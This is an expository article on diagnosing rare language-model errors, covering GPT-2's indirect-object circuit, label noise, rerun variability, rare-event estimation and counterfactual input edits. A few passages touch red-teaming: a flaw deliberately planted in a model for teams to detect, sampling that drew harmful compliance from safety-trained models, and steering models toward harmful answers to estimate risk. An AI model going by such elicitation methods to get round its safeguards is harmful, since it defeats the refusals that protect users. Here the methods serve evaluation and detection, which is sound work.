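# Explaining a model's rare errors when its typical behavior is correct

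## What a rare error is and what would explain it

A rare error is a wrong output from a language model on a task it usually gets right. The usual account of how a model does a task, such as that it has learned to add or to match brackets, explains its correct answers, so it may leave out the errors entirely. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behavior, aims to supply better accounts. But most of its findings are averages over many inputs, and it is an open question how much they reveal about a single failure.

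The problem is easy to see in a small model doing an artificial task. In indirect object identification (IOI), GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, must complete text such as "Afterwards, Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a bone to" with "Anna". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such examples from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The name that occurs twice is the subject (S), and the other name is the indirect object (IO), which is always the correct answer. They found that GPT-2 small gave IO a higher probability than S in 99.3% of 100,000 examples.

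Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, generated 100,000 test prompts and counted 884 errors, a rate of 0.88%. Two smaller samples gave similar rates, with 135 errors in 13,000 prompts and 95 in 10,000. In one of these errors, GPT-2 small prefers "Courtney" as the continuation of "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". A human reader would find this prompt no harder than the sentence about Anna and Ben.

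### From text to scores

GPT-2 is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. (The IOI sentences use only names, places and objects that are one token long, so a single prediction gives the whole answer.) It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The running list at each position is the residual stream. Layers add to it and do not overwrite it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write the update at layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out a normalization step:

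$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The final state is therefore the original input plus everything the components have added to it, which lets researchers ask how much one component contributed to a given answer.

The $\mathrm{Attn}$ term comes from attention heads, which move information between positions. A head forms a query at one position, compares it with a key at that position and each earlier one, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. It then copies information from those positions in proportion to the weights. In the example, a head at the final "to" can put most of its weight on "Anna" and copy that name to its own position. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. The $\mathrm{MLP}$ term (for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. MLP layers transform the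 information already at a position and often retrieve stored facts, such as the country that Paris is in.

After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. A difference of $d$ between two logits makes one token $e^d$ times as likely as the other. Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 between the right name (IO) and the wrong one (S). At that difference, the right name is about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The right name's average probability was only 49%, because the wrong name and every other token in the vocabulary also get some probability.

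### Error and margin

An error therefore needs a definition that specifies which answers are in the running. Zhang, Geng and colleagues fix a correct answer $y(x)$ for each prompt $x$, and a set $K(x)$ of candidate answers. With $z(k \mid x)$ for the logit of candidate $k$, the model's choice is

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_{k \in K(x)} z(k \mid x)$$

and the model errs when $\hat{y}(x) \neq y(x)$. The error rate is the probability of this event over the prompts that make up the task. The margin is the logit of the correct answer minus that of its strongest rival:

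$$m(x) = z(y(x) \mid x) - \max_{k \in K(x),\, k \neq y(x)} z(k \mid x)$$

A choice is correct if the margin is positive and an error if it is negative, and a fixed rule settles exact ties. IOI has only two candidates, so the margin is $z(\mathrm{IO} \mid x) - z(\mathrm{S} \mid x)$. A prompt that GPT-2 small would actually continue with "the" therefore still counts as correct if "Anna" outranks "Ben". The margin also distinguishes near ties from clear errors. At $-0.1$ the two names are almost equally likely, while at $-3$ the wrong name is about 20 times as likely as the right one.

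The description "the model always picks the right name" matches GPT-2 small's behavior on 99,116 of the 100,000 test prompts, or 99.1%, but explains none of the 884 errors. A description that predicts errors at the true rate, but on randomly chosen prompts, matches only about 98.2% of the time and identifies about eight of the 884 errors by chance. Ranking the two by overall agreement therefore favors the description that predicts no errors.

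Wang and colleagues give a more informative description of how GPT-2 small does the task: find all the names, remove any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. A program that followed these steps would never fail on an IOI sentence, so they don't explain why the model outputs "Courtney", though they are a good summary of why it outputs "Anna".

This problem arises only on tasks the model almost always gets right. Zhang, Geng and colleagues also studied a task in which a four-layer model must supply the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. The model gets 3,536 of 10,000 prompts wrong, so "always right" would be a clearly inaccurate description of it.

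### The concepts and tools of interpretability

A feature is a direction in a model's internal activity that stands for a recognizable concept. Researchers look for directions because many single neurons appear to respond to several unrelated concepts. Steering means changing a model's behavior by adding to or scaling its internal activity. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a well-known example. Researchers at the company amplified a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in one of its models, and the model then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

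A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's internal activity. For instance, they could train a probe on the activity at the final "to" to report which of the two names occurred twice. Barez and colleagues caution that a successful probe shows that the information is present but doesn't show that the model uses it. When the model gives the wrong name, a probe might still correctly identify the repeated one.

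A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections proposed as the mechanism the model uses for a task. Amodei gives the example of a model naming the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" leads to "Austin". For IOI, Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads. Its main groups follow the three steps above: Duplicate Token Heads detect the repeated name, S-Inhibition Heads steer later attention away from it, and Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name. Wang and colleagues also found heads that work against the correct answer. They speculated that these "Negative Name Movers" help the model hedge, so that its penalty in training is smaller when it is wrong.

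Researchers can test such a proposal by ablation, which replaces a component's activity to remove its specific contribution. Wang and colleagues found that setting the activity to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on its usual average level. They instead replaced each head's activity with its average over sentences from the same template with three different names. This average keeps the information that a name belongs in that place but removes which name it was. Researchers can also use the activity from a single other input.

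Activation patching copies internal activity from one run of the model into another. Suppose a researcher runs GPT-2 small on the sentence in which Ben gives the bone, but replaces one attention head's activity with that head's activity from a run in which Anna gives it. If the output moves from "Anna" toward "Ben", that head carried information about who gave the bone.

Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit, with everything else ablated, preserves the full model's behavior. Zhang, Geng and colleagues compute it for IOI from average margins:

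$$F = \frac{\bar{m}_C - \bar{m}_\emptyset}{\bar{m}_M - \bar{m}_\emptyset}$$

Here $\bar{m}_C$ is the circuit's average margin, $\bar{m}_M$ is the full model's, and $\bar{m}_\emptyset$ is that of an empty circuit, with every component ablated. A value of 1 means the circuit and the model have the same average margin. The 26-head circuit scores 0.956 under mean ablation.

That is a high score, but rare errors barely affect it. Suppose the model's margin were $-1$ on each of its errors and a circuit's margin were $+1$ on the same inputs, so that the circuit made none of the model's mistakes. At an error rate of 0.88%, the average margin would rise by less than 0.02, compared with a typical value of 3.56. Error agreement, the share of the model's errors on which a circuit gives the same wrong answer, therefore has to be measured separately.

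The way researchers find circuits also tends to favor typical behavior. Barez and colleagues distinguish task-level circuits, which describe how a model handles a whole class of inputs, from query-level circuits, which describe its computation on one prompt. To find task-level circuits, researchers combine scores across inputs "to reduce example-specific noise". Whatever tipped the model toward "Courtney" on one sentence is also example-specific, so averaging may remove it too. They also note that even when a circuit captures the main mechanism, components outside it may handle edge cases. Query-level methods avoid the averaging and most often produce an attribution graph, a map of which features influenced other features and the output on one input.

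### Four meanings of "why did it fail?"

Two people who ask why the model wrote "Courtney" may want different kinds of explanation. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts explanations by whether they attribute an output to parts of the input, parts of the model, or examples in the training data. According to the paper, separate research communities grew up around these three kinds but use much the same techniques. Researchers change something and measure the effect, estimate that effect from gradients, or fit a simple linear model to the results of many changes.

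An explanation of the error can cover the input, the computation, or both. Explaining it through the input means finding which words led GPT-2 small to choose "Courtney" over "Sara". We could test whether the model would have chosen "Sara" if the sentence had mentioned a school instead of a hospital, or if the two names had come in the other order. Explaining it through the computation means finding which attention heads and MLP layers pushed the logit of "Courtney" above that of "Sara".

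The training-data version identifies the texts whose removal or reweighting in training would have produced a model that gets this sentence right. The direct test is to remove a text, retrain the model and compare the results. Doing this for every text is impractical, so researchers mostly rely on estimates.

A fourth question, outside this scheme, is which other inputs fail in the same way. An error is systematic if it recurs across a group of inputs that someone can describe. It is sporadic if no such group has been found yet, or if it comes and goes on the same input. Studying only one prompt cannot show which kind of error it is.

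Answering one of these questions rarely answers another. If replacing "bone" with a different object fixed the model's error on the sentence about Sara and Courtney, we would know that the word mattered, but not which heads responded to it or whether the model also fails on other sentences that mention bones. Someone deciding whether to rely on the model most needs an answer to the fourth question, which explanations of the first three kinds may not provide.

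### Two expectations from 2025

In April 2025 Amodei argued that interpretability could greatly improve people's ability to "set bounds on the range of possible errors". In his view, developers grow AI models more than they build them, so nobody can say precisely why a model "occasionally makes a mistake despite usually being accurate". Businesses hold back from using AI in some financial and safety-critical settings because a few mistakes could do great harm and no one can fully set the limits of a model's behavior.

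Amodei's optimism rested on recent results. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one mid-sized commercial model, though the true number of concepts might be a billion or more, and had begun to trace circuits. In one exercise, colleagues planted a flaw in a model and several teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. Anthropic's stated goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. A bound on errors is a much stronger claim than an explanation of one error, because it has to hold for inputs that nobody has tried.

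A month later, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that compact mechanistic explanations of large models may not exist. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind fills about a paragraph. If a paragraph were enough, the model itself could probably be far smaller. Much of a model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule gets right, so a summary of the main patterns leaves out the many rare cases, which are often where the risks are.

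Hendrycks also pointed to the field's record, including a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the components behind one task, and those components did less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks would rather work from the top down, studying patterns of activity across many neurons.

The argument about size is strongest against a complete account of a large model and weaker against an explanation of one failure, which needs to cover only what the model did on one input. But the point about edge cases applies directly to rare errors, and GPT-2 small is a fair place to check it. The three-step description is short and accurate, but it leaves out every error.

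Both large company teams in this debate have since narrowed their goals. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which they could measure progress directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, from trying to fully explain how models work to safety research likely to produce useful results within 18 months. That research includes finding the root causes of unwanted behavior, which is close to the problem of explaining a single error.

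Some recent evidence favors the optimists. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates from preliminary audits that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the share depends on what counts as a single function. If it holds, the parts of a large model are much easier to interpret than Hendrycks supposed. Tracing an error would still require finding which combination of those parts produced the wrong answer on that input.

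## Establishing that the error is real and how often it occurs

An apparent error may come from a wrong answer key, or the model may get the same input right on most other runs. Both are worth checking before looking for a cause. The error's frequency is also worth measuring, because it determines how much testing it takes to find more examples.

### Wrong labels

When a model nearly always gets a task right, the answer key may contain more errors than the model makes. If a model answers 99% of questions correctly and 3% of the key's answers are wrong, the model is right and the key wrong on about 3% of questions, while the model is wrong and the key right on about 1%. Roughly three-quarters of the model's apparent errors are then errors in the key, and that share would be larger for a more accurate model.

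In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) looked for flawed questions in fifteen older benchmarks (standard test sets) that many researchers considered solved apart from label noise. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question where at least one model's answer differed from the key. They corrected bad labels and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. One math problem, for example, starts with ten stalls of cows and later refers to "each of the twenty stalls". A perfect score should be possible on the resulting "platinum" benchmarks. Their counts of flaws are lower bounds, because the method misses any bad question on which every model agreed with the key.

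| Benchmark | Flawed questions | Average errors per model, before | After | Share of errors due to flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 30 of 300 | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 27 of 300 | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension) | 90 of 250 | 56.2 | 9.9 | 82% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 5 of 200 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

The share varies so much that nobody can assume it for a new benchmark. On Winograd, nearly all the apparent errors were real.

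Some of the errors that survived the cleaning were systematic. Vendrow and colleagues noticed in one model's written reasoning that, when asked which of two events happened second, it named the first. They generated more questions in the same format, and three models each failed on over 85% of them. In another case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 students by 6 seats per bus to get 737 buses, then rounded up to 738 because there can't be a fraction of a bus. It did this more often when the answer had few divisors, and 20% of the time when the answer was prime. These models date from 2024 and newer ones may not share the faults, but confirming that one error is real and then generating similar questions still works as a way to see whether it recurs.

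The label for the sentence about Sara and Courtney is not in doubt, because the template that generated the sentence also determines the right answer.

### Running the same input again

A model's output usually involves some chance, and the temperature setting controls how much. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax, so a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At a temperature of 0, the software instead picks the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

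A wrong answer at temperature 1 therefore doesn't imply a negative margin. On a typical IOI prompt, sampling from GPT-2 small would produce the wrong name about once for every 35 right ones. Anyone trying to explain such an error should first rerun the prompt at temperature 0 or, better, read the logits. If the correct answer has the highest logit, the wrong answer came from random sampling, and there may be little else to explain.

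Even at temperature 0, the output can change between runs. Computers round the results of their arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of addition. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that these tiny differences can change which token scores highest when the top two are nearly tied. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) credits researchers at Thinking Machines Lab with pointing out that the computation can be exactly repeatable for a given batch, but users don't control which batch their request lands in.

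*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several types of processor and batch sizes. Probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 shifted noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly changed. An error with a margin just below zero may therefore disappear on a rerun, while one with a margin of $-3$ should persist. Long answers are more likely to change than short ones, because a single changed token alters the input for every token after it. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), specialized software can make repeated runs bit-for-bit identical, though this has drawbacks. Anyone with their own copy of a model can also run the input alone, with fixed settings, and record the margin.

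A handful of reruns can still miss a rare error. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests. When each request was sampled 10,000 times at temperature 1, it complied at least once with 74% of them. These are failures of safety training rather than wrong answers, but the same arithmetic applies to any output with a small probability on a given input.

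### Bias and variance

Repeated runs also make it possible to measure how consistent an error is. Take a multiple-choice question. Let $y$ be a list with a 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, let $f$ be the same kind of list for the option the model picks on one run, and let $\bar{f}$ be the average of $f$ over many runs. Then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert y - f\rVert^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert y - \bar{f}\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert f - \bar{f}\rVert^2$$

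The left side is just the share of runs on which the model is wrong. On the right, the first term is the (squared) bias, which measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one. The other term is the variance, which measures how much single runs differ from that average. Here are three possible results of asking a four-option question 30 times:

| Result of 30 runs | Error | Bias | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
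|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same wrong option every time | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Right 27 times, one wrong option 3 times | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| Each of the three wrong options 10 times | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 33% |

A majority vote over many runs would fix the error in the middle row but not the errors in the other two rows. Someone who saw only one of the three bad runs in the middle row could not tell that error from the one in the top row.

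Even an error that recurs on every rerun may be limited to that one input, so reruns alone cannot show that it is systematic.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this kind of split to study how AI systems fail. They ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models at least 30 times on each question or task, including science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Their main measure uses the probabilities that models assign to the options, but the version above gave similar patterns. They call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

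That share rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions tend to get longer reasoning, which could explain the trend, so Hägele and colleagues also compared runs on the same question. Runs with longer-than-median reasoning were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. But giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

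In the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters, larger models were more accurate at every difficulty level. As model size increased, errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment with transformers trained to imitate a simple optimization procedure, bias fell faster than variance as the models got larger.

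The result on easy questions is more relevant to rare errors. If it holds for other models, a larger share of the few mistakes that larger models make on easy tasks will be ones they repeat, so rerunning the input will fix fewer of them. Hägele and colleagues confirmed that averaging helps only with inconsistent errors. On science questions, averaging $E$ of o4-mini's answers divided the variance by about $E$ and left the bias unchanged.

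For the multiple-choice questions, each run also used a different random set of worked examples in the prompt. Some of the measured variance therefore reflects sensitivity to the prompt's wording, and a reader who checks a single error by rerunning the exact same prompt could see less variance.

### Estimating the rate from a sample

To estimate how often errors occur, the simplest method is to draw $n$ inputs at random from the task, count the $k$ failures and compute $\hat{p} = k/n$. If the draws are independent, $k$ follows a binomial distribution, and an approximate 95% interval for the true rate is

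$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

For the 884 errors in 100,000 IOI prompts, this gives 0.88% ± 0.06 percentage points. The smaller samples of 10,000 and 13,000 prompts give 0.95% ± 0.19 points and 1.04% ± 0.17 points. Both intervals contain 0.88%, so the three counts are consistent with one underlying rate.

The formula fails when there are few failures. With none at all, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the model could never fail. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate $p$ could be before a clean result would be surprising. The chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

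$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model makes no errors in $n$ trials, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about $3/n$, a result known as the rule of three. Many of the models that Vendrow and colleagues tested made no errors on the 150 cleaned questions of the easiest math benchmark. That score rules out only error rates above about 2%, and a model with a 1% error rate would achieve it 22% of the time.

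If an error's true rate is one in 10,000 inputs, a test of 1,000 inputs has a 10% chance of containing at least one example. The chance rises to 63% with 10,000 inputs and 95% with 30,000. Measuring the rate to within 20% takes nearly a million inputs, because the relative width of the confidence interval depends on the number of failures observed, and about 96 are needed.

A single observed failure is weak evidence about the error rate. If a tester sees exactly one failure in 10,000 trials, the exact 95% binomial confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The lower end is the rate at which one or more failures would have a 2.5% chance of occurring, and the upper end is the rate at which one or fewer would. An error that a user noticed and reported is even weaker evidence, since nobody knows how many correct answers went unreported.

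These calculations assume that the test inputs resemble the ones that matter and that the draws are independent. Thirty runs of one question count as thirty trials for the failure rate on that question, but as only one trial for the rate across the task.

### Errors too rare to sample

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested methods for estimating how often a particular token gets the highest logit, when this happens too rarely for ordinary testing to measure. Wu and Hilton used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Python tokens or English words. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find tokens with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method was then limited to 65,536 runs of the model, so few that direct sampling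 would almost always find nothing.

One family of methods is importance sampling. The tester draws inputs from an altered distribution $q$ in which failures are common, and corrects for the alteration by weighting each failure by how much less likely that input is under the real distribution $p$:

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[\text{failure}] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{failure on } x]\right]$$

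Suppose a model fails exactly when an input contains a certain phrase, and one input in a million contains it. If the tester puts the phrase into half of the test inputs and changes nothing else, each failure gets a weight of two in a million. Half of the tests fail, so the weighted average is one in a million, which is the model's true failure rate.

It is hard to find a good $q$ without knowing what causes the failure. Wu and Hilton tried two methods. The simpler one starts from the real distribution and uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position raises the target's logit. It makes the tokens that raise it more likely, draws a new batch, and repeats. Because it treats positions separately, it can miss a failure that depends on a combination of tokens, such as the last two being the same. The other method takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one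 token at a time and favoring inputs that give the target a high logit.

The second family, activation extrapolation, doesn't search for failing inputs at all. It collects the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and estimates how often that activity would stray far enough to cause the failure. The better of the two versions that Wu and Hilton tested works as follows:

1. Record the model's final internal activity on many random inputs, just before the step that turns it into logits.
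2. Find a direction in which a small push would make the target token win.
3. Split each recording into a part along that direction and a remainder, in such a way that the two are uncorrelated.
4. Combine every part with every remainder. With 65,536 recordings, this yields about 4.3 billion artificial ones.
5. Count the share of these in which the target token has the highest logit.

Step 4 assumes that the part and the remainder are independent, which is stronger than assuming they are uncorrelated. The cruder version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, then uses the curve to estimate the chance that the gap reaches zero.

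Both importance samplers did better than both extrapolation methods, and the bell curve method was barely better than guessing the same constant for every token. The gradient method did best on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton still saw promise in extrapolation, because importance sampling has to find failing inputs, which is sometimes practically impossible. For example, if a model scrambled its input with a cryptographic function, nobody could find an input that produced a chosen output, but the probability of that output would be easy to estimate by treating outputs as random.

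Wu and Hilton's ranking has not held up well. Their score is undefined for estimates of exactly zero, and many of the importance samplers' estimates were zero. They therefore first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran the comparison on the same models with a score that needs no such adjustment. The importance samplers often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the extrapolation method in the list above gave estimates that were too high.

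Parulekar and Liu also added a method that breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones, each defined by a threshold on the target token's margin. If one in ten of the remaining cases passes each threshold, six thresholds are enough to reach a one-in-a-million event. At each step, the method discards the internal states that fall short, copies the rest, and varies the copies in ways that fit a statistical model of typical activity. It was less biased than the older extrapolation method, and matched or beat it when the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. When the score penalized underestimates much more, the older method did better because it tended to overestimate. Both methods rely on simplified assumptions about how internal activity varies, and the transformers tested have at most four layers.

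Work on larger models has mostly estimated a different quantity, the probability of a bad output on one fixed prompt. Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to whole responses by steering a model toward harmful answers, sampling from the steered version, and weighting each response by its probability under the original model relative to the steered one. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They also estimated rates of hallucination (made-up information), which is closer to the errors discussed here. The main danger, described in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), is that the altered model may seldom produce some kind of failure that the original does produce. A few samples can then receive enormous weights, and the estimate becomes very noisy or collapses.

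*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a rare output occurs without altering the model. The method generates many responses in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by the model's internal activity. It copies responses in small groups and drops some from large groups, using weights to keep the overall estimate unbiased. Later in the response, it groups them by how bad the text already is. On one story prompt, a small model produced a toxic continuation about 1.24 times in 100,000. The best version of the method gave an average estimate of 1.29 in 100,000 over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each.

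Single runs varied around that average with a standard deviation of 2.0 in 100,000, which is larger than the probability itself, and the method was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling. But grouping only by how bad the text was turned out to be less efficient than direct sampling, so the advantage came from the internal activity, which evidently carried some information about a rare outcome before the text showed it.

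### Forecasting from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to estimate how bad the worst input in a much larger deployment will be. Their method uses each test input's elicitation probability $p(x)$, the chance that the model shows the unwanted behavior on input $x$. This probability can show how close the model came to failing even if no test produced the behavior.

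They convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of inputs above a given score is close to a straight line at the top end. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores:

$$\log \Pr[\psi > s] \approx a s + b$$

They then extend it to find the score that one input in $n$ should exceed, which is $-(\log n + b)/a$. Suppose one test input in 100 has a probability above 1.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 6.6%. Their scores are $-1.5$ and $-1.0$, so each tenfold increase in inputs adds 0.5 to the score. One input in 100,000 should then have a score above 0, which corresponds to a probability of 37%.

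Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on Claude models, with generated requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, which takes little compute, but a smaller test with sampled responses also gave accurate forecasts. In every test, the small and large sets of requests came from the same source.

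Later work has found the forecast less dependable. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied it to the probability that a response to a real user's toxic prompt begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. The paper traces the error to three sources. Random noise in the top scores usually makes the forecast too high. If the top end of the distribution is curved, the forecast can err in either direction. If deployment contains a rare kind of input that is missing from the test, the forecast can be far too low.

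Checking for curvature takes a lot of data. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) measured how slowly the upper tail of a model's toxicity scores falls off, with and without noise added to the model's input. The noise seemed to make a large difference with 2,000 prompts, but the difference was 30 times smaller with 30,000, even though the smaller sample had passed a standard test of fit.

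The missing kind of input is the more serious problem for rare errors. If a model's errors are just the extreme end of its ordinary behavior, its near misses can be used to estimate how common they are. If the errors come from a mechanism that ordinary inputs never trigger, there may be no near misses to extrapolate from. Schwarzer and Niekum note that no forecasting method can overcome this when scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones. They instead fine-tune the model until its worst failures follow the line, which cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where the model had to keep a password secret. A developer who can retrain a model could do this, but it doesn't help someone judging an error in an existing model.

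## Comparing the failing input with similar inputs that succeed

Once an error is confirmed, researchers can look for its cause by changing the input slightly and checking whether the model then gets it right. If it does, whatever the edit changed is a candidate cause. This method takes little effort and requires no access to the model's internals.

In an example from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a real user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by its first argument, rounds down and adds the second, so with arguments of 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", with the rest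 of the code unchanged, cut this to 1 in 30. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered the error, while neutral names such as "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. Gemma apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

### Defining the smallest edit

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed this kind of comparison as a general way to explain automated decisions. A bank's model might reject a loan application that it would have approved for a smaller amount, and the difference between the two amounts is a counterfactual explanation of the rejection. To find one, they search for the input $x'$ that solves

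$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f_w(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $f_w$ is the model with its weights $w$ held fixed, and $y'$ is the output we want instead. The squared term measures how far the model's output on $x'$ is from $y'$. The distance $d(x,x')$ measures how much the input has changed, and $\lambda$ sets how much matching $y'$ matters compared with staying close to $x$. In practice, they solve for $x'$ repeatedly, raising $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to $y'$.

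The answer depends on how we measure distance. For tables of numbers, they suggest

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between feature $k$ and its median in the data. A change therefore counts as small if that feature varies widely anyway. Adding up absolute differences also tends to produce solutions that change only a few features, which are easier to understand.

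### Searching over text

This optimization works by adjusting numbers gradually, which can't be done with words. For text, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal as finding the text $x'$ closest to the input $x$ for which $f(x') \neq f(x)$. It measures closeness by counting edits or by comparing the meanings of the two texts.

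That condition is too weak for explaining an error. Changing "terrible" to "great" in a movie review will probably change a model's verdict from negative to positive, but it changes the correct verdict too. To explain an error, we need an edited input whose correct answer we know and which the model gets right. In terms of the margin, this means

$$x^*=\arg\min_{x'}d(x,x')\quad\text{such that}\quad m(x')>0$$

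Renaming the parameters of randomNum met this condition, because the function's true range stayed the same.

The simplest edit is deletion. To explain why a classifier had labeled a web page "adult", an early method by David Martens and Foster Provost found words whose removal changed the label. Deletion can leave broken sentences, so in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) mostly replace words with underscores, which at least indicate to the model that something was there. For long prompts, they can mask whole sentences. Since a model's output can vary from run to run, they look for a change in the probability of the unwanted output rather than in a single response.

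Substitution keeps the text more natural but leaves many more options to search. A 20-word prompt has 20 single words to change, 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, and each word has many possible replacements. Researchers therefore began using language models to propose edits. In 2021, MiCE (minimal contrastive editing) used a language model to fill in masked parts of a text so that a classifier's prediction would change, and Polyjuice fine-tuned GPT-2 to rewrite a text using a chosen type of edit.

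Newer methods add feedback. In *iFlip*, by Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), a language model rewrites the input, the model under study classifies the result, and the rewriter tries again if the prediction hasn't changed. Between attempts, the rewriter receives the classifier's confidence, a list of influential words, or a written critique. With Llama 3.3 70B as the rewriter and written critiques as feedback, iFlip changed the predictions of BERT, a much smaller and older model, on 90% of news articles, compared with 64% for the best of three earlier methods. But the task was to change which topic BERT assigned, and the rewritten articles were often very different from the originals. Many of the edits probably changed the true topic as well, so a high flip rate doesn't imply that the method would be good at explaining errors.

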